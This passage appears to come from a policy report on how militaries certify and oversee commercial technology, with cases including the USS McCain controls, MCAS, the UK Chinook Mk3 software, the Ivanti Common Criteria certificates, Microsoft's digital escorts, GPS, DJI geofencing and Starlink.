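Better training would have needed better documents. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's manual didn't fully explain how to split steering and speed between stations in backup mode, or mention the on-screen button that kept the two shafts working together. The chief petty officer in charge of training sailors on the system had received at most an hour of instruction. He and Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy spokesman said there was "no single cause" and stressed human error and complacency, while Northrop Grumman defended its system. Miller and colleagues place more of the blame on the design than the NTSB does, but bad design and poor training made each other worse, because a crew needs more practice when it is harder to see who has the steering.

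Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was responsible for the Navy's ship programmes, said that no particular Navy specification covered the design of a bridge, so shipbuilders had a large say in it (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Perry's 1994 memorandum had put industry standards ahead of military ones, and ASTM F1166, a guide to designing marine equipment around the people who use it, was a suitable industry standard. The Navy apparently had not made sure that its contractors followed it, since the NTSB had to recommend that the Navy apply its principles when modernising steering controls.

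The NTSB also recommended that destroyers with this system stay in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Such an order would restore the two-person check without changing the product. When the Navy asked its crews about the controls, their most common request was for physical throttles. Galinis put the touch screens in the "just because you can doesn't mean you should" category. In 2019 the Navy planned to install the first new throttles the following summer, and by December it intended to refit 32 destroyers over seven years with throttles and simpler touch screens. A pair of levers lets a sailor see and feel whether the two shafts match, which directly addresses the second error on the McCain but does less about steering control moving to another station unnoticed.

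### Would a more defensive product have helped?

Both failures arose from how a product interacted with the ship and its crew. The NTSB found nothing wrong with the electrical, mechanical or hydraulic parts of the McCain's steering and propulsion, and the Yorktown's network recovered once someone changed a number. Sound components didn't prevent the failures because someone had left out a check or chosen a mode that removed one, and the people at the controls didn't know what would happen as a result.

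Two accidents can't show that commercial technology made warships more dangerous. Both ships' control systems combined commercial and military work, so not every failure can be blamed on civilian design. Navy destroyers had used the touch-screen system for years without a major incident. Two months before the McCain accident, the USS Fitzgerald, which didn't have that system, collided with a cargo ship, and seven sailors died.

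A more defensive component would probably have contained the Yorktown failure. Thomas Temin, GCN's editor, wrote in *It's a smart lesson* (1998) that anyone who deploys commercial products must design the system carefully "to protect users from themselves". Rejecting a zero is easy and takes away nothing a captain needs. An application that could fail without taking down the network would have limited the damage even from a bad value that nobody had anticipated. But CAE's production software already had the field checks. They would have helped only if CAE had made them impossible to leave out, or if the Navy had refused to send the ship on a mission without them.

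This reply works less well for the McCain. Requiring two sailors to confirm a transfer prevents accidents, but it could leave a ship without steering if an attack destroyed one of the stations. No single setting suits both situations, and an AI developer who builds in a request for human confirmation may face the same problem. The maker could still have made it much easier to see which station had the steering. A larger display would have helped in either mode without slowing a crew that had to take over after an attack.

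## How do militaries certify aircraft whose makers hold the evidence?

An air force that buys a converted airliner has more to start from than the US Navy had with its destroyers' bridges. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a civil regulator that the design is safe, and the military can build on the regulator's findings. But those findings are about the aircraft's use as an airliner, while the US Navy's P-8A Poseidon, based on the Boeing 737, hunts submarines, and the US Air Force's KC-46A, based on the Boeing 767, refuels other aircraft in flight.

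### Two approvals for one aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The applicant must show through analysis and testing that the design meets published airworthiness rules. For a major change to an approved design, the certificate holder can apply to amend the certificate, or anyone can apply for a supplemental one.

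The KC-46 needed approval for both kinds of change. Boeing (2017) announced an amended certificate for the base aircraft, the 767-2C, after tests of its electronics, automatic flight controls and new fuel system. Boeing (2018) then announced a supplemental certificate for the equipment that makes it a tanker, including the boom that passes fuel to another aircraft. The Air Force still had to issue a military type certificate, because the FAA can't certify every military function. Operational crews could not fly the aircraft without both the civil and the military approval, according to *KC-46A*, a 2018 report by the Department's operational test office (DOT&E).

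The test office's findings also show that a civil approval may say little about whether an aircraft can do a military job. The boom met the FAA's criteria, but its operators, who guide it using a camera display, kept touching the receiving aircraft with it in the wrong place. Boeing traced the problem to a display that wasn't sharp enough, but its software changes didn't adequately fix it. The test office expected the contact to harm stealth aircraft most, a risk the FAA has little reason to consider.

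*FAA's *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015)* sets out four levels of approval for military equipment on a civil design:

| Level | What the FAA approves | What the military still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The equipment, its installation and its operation, as on a civil aircraft | Whether its own use matches the approved one |
| Limited | The equipment and its installation, with restrictions on operation | Whether the equipment does its military job |
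| Safe carriage | The equipment as dead weight, disconnected from power | Everything that happens once someone switches it on |
| Provisions only | Mounts, wiring and power for equipment to come later | The equipment, its installation and its operation |

The FAA generally won't certify guns, missiles, bombing systems or electronic jammers. The military can also accept higher risks than a civil regulator would, because its missions may include combat.

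### What carries over from the civil certificate?

Under the US Air Force's *Commercial Derivative Aircraft Airworthiness* (2021), the service accepts the FAA's certification where the aircraft's military configuration, usage and operating environment are consistent with those the FAA approved. The service has to assess everything else itself, and it may have to reopen questions the FAA has settled if a military use affects them. For example, a finding about the fuel system of a 767 may still hold for a tanker on a routine flight, but may need to be reassessed if the tanker will fly in ways no airline would.

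The FAA is just as careful about evidence from the military. If a contractor wants to rely on earlier military tests, the FAA asks for complete records and proof that the tested item represents the one going into the aircraft. Showing that the item is similar to other approved military hardware isn't enough.

Assessing each change separately can miss a hazard that arises from two changes together. The FAA therefore warns in its order that the contractor may need to redo the hazard assessment for the whole aircraft. But military modifications fall outside the civil certificate, so the FAA can't require the contractor to submit the new assessment, and the military has to insist on it instead.

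*USAF Type Certification of Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (Morgan and Ligon, 2007), a joint Air Force and FAA briefing, warned that equipment waived from civil approval often went into aircraft without military technical oversight. Programme offices had bought the aircraft expecting FAA certification to be sufficient, so they often had no plan for the items it left out, and some lacked the engineers to assess them. The briefing does not count such cases. They are plausible, though, because an unapproved item prevents a civil aircraft from getting a standard certificate, whereas a military office could accept the item.

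The P-8A shows why a military might switch off a protection that the FAA has approved. A 737 warns its pilots if they extend the flaps beyond a certain point with the landing gear up, since they may be about to land without wheels. P-8A crews sometimes fly that way on purpose while searching at low level. Lieutenant Commander Will Nuse, a Navy test pilot, says in Ayton's *Efficient acquisition, effective aeroplane* that the aircraft has a low-level mode that locks out some of these alerts. That seems sensible, since crews would learn to ignore a warning that sounded throughout a patrol. But the Navy needs its own evidence that low-level patrols are safe with the alerts off, because airlines built their safety record with them on.

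### MCAS on a tanker and on an airliner

Boeing used the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft pitches up too far, on both the KC-46 tanker and the 737 MAX airliner. The tanker needs it because moving and delivering fuel changes its balance, and the airliner needs it because of the position of its engines.

The function has stronger protections on the KC-46 than it had on the original 737 MAX. According to Air Force Magazine, the KC-46 version compares readings from two sensors and disengages when the pilot moves the controls. The original 737 MAX version relied on one sensor and could switch itself back on and push the nose down again while the pilots were pulling it up. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

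If software reads only one sensor, it can't distinguish a false reading from a real emergency, whereas a disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong. Quartz's *Boeing's 737 Max MCAS has better-designed military forerunner* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Boeing had not carried the tanker's safeguards over to the airliner. Boeing replied that the two systems were not directly comparable. aeroTELEGRAPH's *Boeing already has a safe MCAS* explains that the tanker has a more advanced flight-control computer, which makes it easier to compare sensors. This may explain why Boeing couldn't just copy the tanker's version, but it doesn't explain why one sensor would be enough for an airliner.

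The FAA had certified the 737 MAX with MCAS installed, so a buyer could not tell from the function's name or the civil approval which protections came with it. The civil version of MCAS had weaker protections than the military one, which shows that military versions are not always the ones that lose safeguards.

After the second crash, General David Goldfein, the Air Force's chief of staff, told its leaders to ensure that training in emergency procedures and simulators was adequate. The service also reviewed past mishaps involving autopilots, without focusing on any aircraft type. The Air Force told Air Force Magazine that testing of the KC-46 had produced no unexpected activations and that its design differed in the ways described above. It was also awaiting the results of Boeing's review of the 737 MAX system, in case they affected the tanker.

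The difference in design was good evidence that the same accident was unlikely on the KC-46. The clean test record was weaker evidence, because a sensor fault may be too rare to occur during a test programme unless engineers simulate one. The Air Force acknowledged that the KC-46 programme office had no insight into the 737 MAX or the lessons learned from it. Air Force representatives had met Boeing after the first crash, but they depended on Boeing to tell them what it knew about an aircraft the Air Force hadn't bought.

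### The eight Chinooks that could not be cleared

Britain's Ministry of Defence had a worse problem with missing evidence. In 1995 it ordered 14 Chinook Mk2a helicopters from Boeing, then had eight modified for special forces as the Mk3, which had a different cockpit. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), on an inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee, notes that the six unmodified helicopters flew satisfactorily from the start. The eight Mk3s arrived in 2001 and went into storage.

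The Mk3 was a special version of a military helicopter, made for one customer, rather than a commercial product. It is still relevant to commercial buying because the ministry wanted changes to an existing design while the maker held the evidence about its software. Buyers of commercial technology are often in the same position. In the United States, the 1994 Act's presumption in favour of sellers' data restrictions can make it harder for them to get that evidence.

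*Ministry of Defence* (2008), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, acknowledged that Boeing had fulfilled its contract, but the software did not meet British airworthiness standards. The ministry had failed to secure access to the source code, the form of a program that engineers can read and check, so it couldn't show that the modified cockpit was safe. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported that the eight helicopters, which cost £259 million, could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet.

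Public Finance blamed unreliable cockpit software, while the committee's 2009 report put more weight on the lack of proof that the software was sound. These are different faults, since software can be sound even if no one outside the company can show that it is. The motive is also disputed. According to Army Technology, The Times accused officials of choosing their own avionics software to save money, and the ministry denied this but admitted the error.

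The ministry's first solution, Fix to Field, was meant to make the Mk3 usable as it was, but it led to about five years of negotiation and slow decisions. In March 2007, when troops in Afghanistan urgently needed helicopters, the ministry abandoned Fix to Field and decided to convert the Mk3s to the standard of the older Mk2. The auditors found that officials had analysed this decision less than was usual for so large an investment. The committee added that officials hadn't consulted Boeing about cost or time, and that the estimate later rose by 70%.

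The conversion worked. In effect, the ministry replaced software it couldn't check with equipment it already knew how to approve. FlightGlobal reported the first flight of a converted helicopter, with avionics similar to those on the rest of the fleet. AINonline's *UK Chinook Upgrade Flies, More Details Emerge* (2011) reported that the eight helicopters had only just entered service, about ten years after delivery. The National Audit Office put the total cost at about £422 million.

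Keeping the helicopters on the ground also created safety risks. Special forces flew Mk2s with an added night-vision package that made them harder to fly, and the ministry's assessment treated the package as a key risk to airworthiness. Other troops made more journeys on dangerous roads. But waiving the strict rule would have meant flying at night and near the ground with a cockpit nobody could show was safe. It would have been better to solve the problem before signing the contract, when the ministry could still have made access to the code a condition of buying.

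In the Ministry of Defence's *MoD response to PAC report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2009), Quentin Davies, the minister for defence equipment, accepted the criticism and said the ministry had acted on the lessons. Leigh advised making as few changes as possible to off-the-shelf equipment. A buyer who can't avoid changes can learn more from the US Air Force, which now tells its programme offices to use contracts to secure access to the FAA-approved data they will need.

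### Judging bought-in software by its hazards

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department's standard for system safety, engineers use such evidence to assess hazards, meaning the ways a system could injure people or damage equipment or the environment. They start with the complete system, list its hazards, and rate each by how severe the result could be and how likely it is. For software, they consider how much control it has over the hazard, from none to full control with no time for anyone to intervene. They don't rely on likelihood in the same way because past failures are a poor guide to how likely a program is to fail in a new setting.

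Severity and control together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. This applies to purchased software too, so a program has no fixed safety rating that a buyer can look up. On the Navy's older P-3 patrol aircraft, as Ayton describes, a crew member in the back drew a pattern for dropping sonar buoys and the pilots flew it by hand. On the P-8A, the same crew member can steer the aircraft left and right through the mission system. An identical pattern-drawing program would need more scrutiny on the P-8A because a mistake could turn the aircraft.

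For the most critical software, the standard calls for analysis of the code itself. A buyer without the source code has to find other evidence, give the software less control, or ask a responsible official to accept the remaining risk.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the main theoretical argument for starting with the system in *Engineering a Safer World*. She argues that safety is a property of systems and is distinct from reliability. A reliable component meets its specification, but an accident can happen even when every component does so, if the parts interact in a way the designers didn't foresee. Nobody can tell whether a nuclear plant is safe by examining one valve. The McCain collision fits the argument well, as does the original MCAS, since the software could follow its design exactly and still push the nose down because of a false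 reading.

A judgement about a system is only as good as the evidence about its parts. To decide that two sensors are enough, someone has to know how each one fails and whether something like ice could block both at once. The ministry had eight complete Chinooks to test, but flying them couldn't make up for what it didn't know about their software, because no test programme covers every combination of inputs. Leveson doesn't object to collecting evidence about components, only to treating sound components as proof of a safe system.

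A buyer sometimes needs less evidence about a component if it is isolated from the rest of the aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, if mission equipment can only receive data from the aircraft, the FAA can treat the equipment's software as having no effect on the aircraft's safety. If the equipment also sends data, the aircraft's own systems have to keep that data separate from their other functions. If they can't, the evidence for the mission software has to match the hazards that software could cause. When the software's developers didn't follow the FAA's usual process, the FAA can accept other evidence, but someone still has to supply it.

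A buyer can easily isolate a camera that only records, but isolation doesn't help with MCAS, which is designed to move the aircraft, or with a cockpit display that a pilot has to trust at night. For those systems, the buyer needs evidence from inside the product, and for AI models even the maker may not have enough of it.

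## What does a security evaluation of commercial software prove?

Britain's Ministry of Defence couldn't show that the software in its Chinooks was safe, partly because it had no right to see the source code. Buyers of commercial security software usually have the same problem. Governments have a partial remedy, in which the maker shows its design documents, and sometimes part of its code, to an independent laboratory. The buyer still doesn't see the code, but gets a certificate based on the laboratory's review.

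These evaluations follow an international standard, the Common Criteria. Thirty-five countries belonged to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates by July 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025).

### Profiles, targets and levels

A reader of a certificate needs three terms, which Common Criteria (2022) defines roughly as follows:

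- A protection profile sets out the security needs for a type of product, such as an operating system, whichever company makes it.
- A security target sets out the security requirements for one particular product.
- An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked the product against its security target.

A high evaluation level does not guarantee strong protection. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer security researcher Jonathan Shapiro imagines a program that paints the screen red very reliably. It could earn an EAL4 rating and still be useless to someone who needs a black screen.

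In the United States, commercial laboratories do the evaluations, and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) manages, checks their reports and issues the certificates. The maker picks the laboratory, pays it, and helps decide which features it will test. This gives the laboratory some reason to please the maker, so the reliability of an evaluation depends heavily on NIAP's checks. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), a study for the government, found that tight budgets and a shortage of qualified staff had limited those checks.

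### The policy that made evaluation compulsory

In January 2000 an interagency committee issued NSTISSP 11, a policy on commercial products with security functions. CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) explains that from January 2001 agencies had to prefer evaluated products, and from 1 July 2002 they could buy only evaluated products for systems that handle national security information. According to Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002), the message to contractors was to build security into systems and stop adding it afterwards.

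The policy restored some of the independent testing that Perry's reforms had cut back, though the government no longer wrote all the requirements or ran the tests. The committee expected fairly little from the policy. In its fact sheet, it promised "some assurances that these products perform as advertised" and warned that agencies must still integrate the products properly and have the whole system approved.

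The committee also let agencies keep products they had already bought. If no evaluated product met a need, a senior official could defer compliance, normally for up to a year, provided the agency required the maker to submit its product for evaluation. If the product then failed, the agency's chief information officer could accept the risk and keep using it. Officials could not defer compliance for encryption products.

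### Windows 2000 and the benign environment

Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 less than four months after the purchasing rule took effect. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) gives the level as EAL4, with an addition for how Microsoft fixed flaws. The certificate covered three editions with one service pack and one further fix, so, strictly speaking, an administrator who installed the next security update was no longer running the evaluated product.

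Common Criteria (1999) required EAL4 evaluators to study the product's high-level and detailed designs, its instructions and a subset of its code. NIAP records that the laboratory, SAIC, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote extra tests where it thought the suite tested too little. The evaluators also had to look for vulnerabilities, but they only had to show that the product could resist attackers with a "low attack potential". The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a maker is likely to find affordable for an existing product line.

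Microsoft's requirements came mainly from NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which NSA had derived from a 1985 military standard. The profile is open about the conditions it assumes, and some military users would not meet them:

| What the profile assumes | How military use may differ |
|---|---|
| Users cooperate and are not hostile | An insider steals files |
| Attempts to break in are accidental or casual | A foreign intelligence service is determined and well funded |
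| Administrators are competent and follow instructions | An administrator is careless or disloyal |
| All connected systems are under the same management | The computer exchanges email with the internet |

NIAP's report assumes slightly less trustworthy users, who "may make attempts to bypass system security controls", but it too assumes "a relatively benign environment". Some military systems run on isolated office networks in guarded buildings, which come fairly close to that. For a computer on the internet, the certificate was weak evidence of protection against the attackers the Department had most reason to fear.

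Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, paraphrased the profile as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also dismissed EAL4 as paperwork and claimed that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that this claim was false, and the standard's text supports Jarvis. However, the standard leaves the size of the code sample to the evaluator's judgement, so a buyer could not tell from the level alone how much code anyone had read.

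Jarvis agreed with Shapiro that the profile could not protect a computer on the internet, but asked who had said it could. In Microsoft (2002), the company's announcement, Richard Clarke, the president's adviser on protecting critical infrastructure, had said only that the certificate gave customers "a higher level of assurance". That was true compared with an unevaluated product. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, and that commercial rivals based on Unix were no better. He was also developing a research system that he expected to earn a much higher level.

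The certificate was accurate, but a purchasing rule requiring one made it easy to overlook the assumptions behind it. Larsen and colleagues reviewed more than 750 comments from people involved with NIAP and concluded that evaluation was useful but that its purpose was neither widely nor well understood. They stressed that it could not replace approval of the complete system. They found too little data on costs and benefits to say whether evaluation was worth the money.

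### Tailored profiles and the Ivanti certificates

The profile for Windows 2000 was valid until December 2009, according to the sec-certs database entry *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*. US policy has since moved to requirements written for particular kinds of technology, according to an NSA brochure (2023). There are separate profiles for operating systems, network devices and virtual private networks (VPNs), which give staff encrypted access to a network over the internet. The standard now defines "exact conformance", under which a product's security target may contain only requirements from the profile. This makes it easier to compare certificates for similar products.

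Tailored profiles should make the tests more relevant, but only if the maker chooses the right one. In February 2024 NIAP certified Ivanti Connect Secure, which Ivanti sold as a VPN. Ivanti had chosen the profile for network devices, so the laboratory had never tested the VPN. NIAP's rules allowed this, although more than 97% of the VPN products on its list had gone through the VPN profile.

The timing was also bad. The Inspector General's advisory gives this sequence for Connect Secure and a related product:

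1. In October 2023 the laboratory searched public records for known vulnerabilities. It finished its evaluation reports on 15 December.
2. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious vulnerabilities. By the end of the month both NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had issued emergency directives about the products.
3. On 6 February the laboratory searched again and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed.
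4. On 8 February Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability. That day and on 14 February it also released replacement patches, because attackers were still breaking in.
5. On 23 February NIAP certified both products.

NIAP officials said they had not known about the fifth vulnerability or the replacement patches. Their policy barred certifying products with known vulnerabilities, but no rule required them to search again before issuing a certificate or to check NSA's directives, which they had access to. CISA later disclosed that attackers had used the Ivanti vulnerabilities to compromise two of its own systems.

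The auditors told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but the products were still on its approved list in July 2025. NSA then agreed to search for new vulnerabilities and bans before each certification, and to show buyers which features a laboratory had tested. NIAP had already begun to require a profile that covers a product's core feature. NIAP removed the versions it had certified in 2024, but newer versions it had certified in June 2025 were still listed when the auditors published their advisory that September.

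The Ivanti certificates were worse than the one for Windows 2000, whose limits a careful buyer could have learned by reading its profile. A buyer who read Ivanti's evaluation documents might have discovered that nobody had tested the VPN, but would have learned nothing about vulnerabilities disclosed after the last search for them.

### Two layers of commercial encryption

NSA doesn't let agencies rely on a single commercial product to protect classified information, whatever its certification. It has long certified special encryption equipment, known as Type 1, for the most sensitive uses. FedTech (2021) reports that NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme is an alternative to that equipment but not a replacement. NSA says the programme is founded on the principle that "properly configured and layered solutions" can adequately protect classified data. Its policy is to consider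 the programme first when a customer needs such protection.

NSA publishes a design, called a capability package, for each kind of job, such as linking two offices across the internet. The customer chooses products from NSA's list of approved components, configures them as the design requires, and registers the result with NSA for approval. NSA explains that in the package for stored data, two independent layers of encryption protect information up to top secret while the device is off or nobody has logged in. Once the user logs in, the data needs other protection.

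The integrator bears much of the responsibility. CNSS, the committee behind the purchasing policy, defines an approved commercial solution as a layered combination of products that meets the security requirements "when properly implemented", so two certified products that are carelessly configured don't qualify.

The case for two layers is partly arithmetical. Suppose each layer fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, an attacker who gets through the outer layer still has only a 1% chance against the inner one:

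0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Both layers then fail in 0.01% of attacks, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The shared cause accounts for a tenth of 1%, or 0.1% of attacks. Each layer also fails separately in the remaining 0.9%, and those failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008% of attacks:

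0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

This is about one attack in 900, eleven times the rate with independent layers. More than nine-tenths of the joint failures come from the shared cause, so better products help less than a buyer might expect. If each layer's failure rate fell tenfold, to 0.1%, the joint rate would also fall about tenfold, whereas with independent layers it would fall a hundredfold. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the joint rate to about 0.02%, even if each layer still failed 1% of the time.

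The 1% and the tenth are only illustrations, and real attackers make the problem worse because they can look for the shared weakness on purpose. There are several likely places to look:

- **The protocol.** NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, a briefing on the programme, requires the inner and outer components to be diverse, but lets both use IPsec, a standard method of encrypting internet traffic.
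- **The code.** Two makers may have built their products on the same open-source library.
- **The algorithms.** NSA's design for stored data takes them from a single approved suite. This is probably still wise, since a less studied algorithm could easily be weaker.
- **The people.** If one team configures both layers, it can make the same mistake in each, and one stolen administrator's password might open both.
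- **The evaluation.** If a profile omits a test, every product evaluated against it may have the same undetected flaw.

Buying from two makers reduces some of these risks, especially the risk of flaws in one company's code, but not the risks from a protocol or administrator that both products share. Two AI safeguards can likewise share a weakness if, for example, the same developer trained both on similar data.

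### Cloud authorisation and the digital escorts

With a cloud service, the vendor keeps the equipment and can change the software at any time, so the buyer also has to judge how the vendor runs it. The US government does this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The provider writes a security plan, an outside assessor tests the service against a standard set of controls, and officials decide whether to authorise it. The Department adds its own requirements according to how sensitive the data is. Its impact level 2 covers information it can release publicly, levels 4 and 5 cover more sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. AI vendors that sell models as cloud services need these authorisations too.

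Part of the judgement is about staff. ProPublica explains that since 2011, cloud companies selling to the government have had to show how they would ensure that people working with federal data had the right authorisations and background checks. The Defense Department also required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Because Microsoft had a global workforce, it worked around this requirement by having engineers abroad, including in China, do maintenance under the supervision of "digital escorts", who were US citizens with security clearances.

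In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China in this way on the Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. It reported that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to police the engineers' work. It described a risk of spying and sabotage rather than a known case of either. The risk was serious because an escort who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether it is harmful. A person who must approve an AI system's actions without understanding them has much the same problem.

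Microsoft and its contractor defended the arrangement. Dudley (2025), in *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*, reports that Microsoft pointed to Lockbox, an internal process for checking whether a request was safe. Insight Global, which supplied escorts, said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trained them. Microsoft nonetheless announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

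It is less clear how much the Department knew. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the Department did not mention work in China or foreign engineers, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. FDD (2025), a think-tank brief, calls the plan's account of the escorts vague and faults both Microsoft's disclosures and the government's oversight. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had created the escorts to satisfy Department officials worried about its foreign staff. Some officials therefore probably knew something at the start, but a later assessor who had only the plan could not have learned about the foreign engineers from it.

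Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the Department's systems, and ordered a review. In August he announced an audit and, according to ProPublica, said vendors should put national security "ahead of profit maximization". In September, while still investigating, the Department banned technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft said it would comply. It had earlier declined to say whether engineers in other countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

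The ban removed the most alarming part of the arrangement but didn't fix the escorts' weakness. The Windows 2000 evaluators had at least tested the functions their certificate named. An assessor could have tested the escorts just as directly, by having an engineer submit a disguised harmful command and checking whether the escort stopped it. But an assessor who didn't know that foreign engineers were submitting the commands wouldn't have seen why that test mattered.

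## Who can switch a safeguard off once the military has the product?

A security certificate describes a product at the time of its evaluation. Whether the safeguards stay in place afterwards depends largely on who can change them. A military that holds the product can often change them itself. For example, the Yorktown's project team left out the field checks on its control system, and the P-8A has a mode that locks out some of the 737's warnings. The vendor of an online service keeps much of that power, and may use it against the wishes of the people who depend on the service. The disputed safeguards on satellites, drones and cloud services are also mostly restrictions on use.

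### Civilian GPS receivers in the Gulf War

The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver work out its position from signals sent by satellites that the US government runs. In 1990 the government had recently begun adding a deliberate error to the public signal, a practice called selective availability, to deny enemies full accuracy. Spirent's *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users* puts a standard receiver's error at about 100 metres with selective availability on and 20 metres with it off. Some military receivers could remove the added error, but civilian ones couldn't.

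The military had far too few GPS receivers of its own when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War* cites a count of 500 demonstration sets in the Army. The Defense Department bought more than 10,000 receivers from Trimble and other makers, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), and the Trimble set used the civilian code. According to *Scientific American*, the standard military set weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000, and some troops had their parents send them civilian receivers.

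The government turned the error off so that troops could get better accuracy from these receivers. It stayed off from August 1990 until July 1991, then was back on until May 2000, when President Clinton ended it for good. Because the military had bought off the shelf, the whole system went without this protection for the length of the war, and anyone else with a civilian receiver, including Iraqi forces, could get the same accuracy.

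How much American troops gained from the more accurate public signal depended on what they were doing. GPS World describes tank drivers who got lost by more than ten miles in the desert, and an error of 100 metres would hardly have mattered to them. It would have mattered much more to the artillery surveyors who also needed receivers, since a circle with a radius of 100 metres covers 25 times the area of one with a radius of 20 metres. But the government couldn't improve the public signal for surveyors alone. Trimble had no control over the safeguard, because it was in the signal and not in the receivers the company sold.

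### DJI's flight zones

DJI, a Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, built flight limits into its product. From 2013, its geofencing software prevented its drones from flying over airports and other sensitive places. On 13 January 2025, DJI updated its flight apps to replace the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can fly past (DJI, 2025).

Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DJI's explanation that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily while regulators worked out their rules. Those rules now require drones in the United States to broadcast an identity, much like a car's licence plate. In effect, the protection moved from the product to the law. It also became weaker in one respect, because broadcasting an identity helps the authorities find a pilot who breaks the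 rules but doesn't stop the flight.

Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against American moves to ban its drones, but the company denied this, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. The dates support the denial, since DJI began making the same change in several European countries in January 2024, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. The threat of a ban may still have made DJI less willing to keep a voluntary protection in the United States, but there is no evidence so far that it did.

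Geofencing and identity broadcasts don't suit soldiers well. A unit may need to fly over an airport, and a drone that broadcasts its identity near the front could help an enemy. If a drone can fly without DJI's servers, an army that holds it can refuse updates or try to alter the software, and DJI can't respond by withdrawing a service. But DJI can remove a safeguard from drones it sold years ago, as long as their owners keep installing updates. Airports also relied on the geofence, although they weren't DJI's customers.

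The US government has also worried about the supplier. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, which bars new sales. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* gives espionage as the main fear. The ban limits future purchases of these drones but does not restore a flight limit on those already in use.

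### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, works differently because a terminal is useless unless the company's satellites serve it. The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian forces came to use them for drone video, artillery fire and command.

The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian attack that year on the Russian fleet off occupied Crimea, using explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast. Snopes (2023) traces how this account changed. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want to escalate the war. Isaacson then agreed that the Ukrainians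 had mistakenly thought they had coverage.

Musk later gave another reason, that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without permission. He added that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn on coverage there. Snopes asked the US Treasury about the sanctions but received no answer before publishing. By Musk's account, SpaceX learned of the operation from urgent calls in the middle of the night, and he decided while it was under way. Refusing to extend a service is milder than cutting it off, but the drones lost their connection either way. Ukraine would have been better off knowing the limits of the coverage before it launched them.

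In a second episode, service was actually shut off, if the witnesses are right. The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, cites three people familiar with an order from Musk, around 30 September 2022, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town.

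SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error. Ukrainian accounts of a blackout at about that time support the three sources, so a deliberate cut seems likely. The reason is much less certain. The sources believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, but Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or how long the outage lasted.

In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent some of those uses. SpaceX also set up Starshield, a version for military users that it supplies under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon.

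### Registering terminals to shut out Russia

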